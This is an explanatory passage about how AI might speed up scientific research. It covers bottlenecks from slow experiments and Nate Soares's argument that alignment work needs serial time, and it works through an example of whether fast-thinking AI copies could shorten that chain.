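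Amodei nevertheless predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That is a tenfold speedup, though the copies might think a hundred times as fast. He argues partly that AI can gradually find ways around the slow steps, for example by learning from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. Research can go ten times as fast only if the steps that don't get faster take up at most 10% of the original time.

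Clark reports that researchers at Google DeepMind also expect physical resources and testing to hold back AI scientists more than a shortage of ideas does. They propose a market to match ideas with scarce experimental resources. AI can't yet run all those experiments itself. On SciUniverse, a benchmark of work in a mostly automated laboratory, the best model passed 45.3% of the tasks.

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. In *A note about differential technological development* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that some alignment research needs serial time, because ideas have to develop one after another and extra people can't replace that process. He concludes that work that helps alignment but also brings powerful AI sooner can do more harm than good.

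Suppose alignment requires 500 researcher-years of work, including a chain of ideas that takes 10 years, and powerful AI is 11 years away. Fifty researchers could finish in 10 years, one year before it arrives. Now suppose a discovery saves 100 researcher-years of parallel work but brings powerful AI two years closer. The chain still takes 10 years and only 9 are left, so hiring another 50 researchers would not finish the work in time.

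AI could shorten the chain by thinking faster, which extra people can't do. If the 10 years were all thinking, copies that think ten times as fast could finish in one year. If half of that time went to experiments with fixed durations, they would need 5.5 years. But developers would have to rely on those copies before solving alignment, and the copies could bring powerful AI closer. Faster copies would help only if they shortened the alignment work by more than they shortened the time left to do it.
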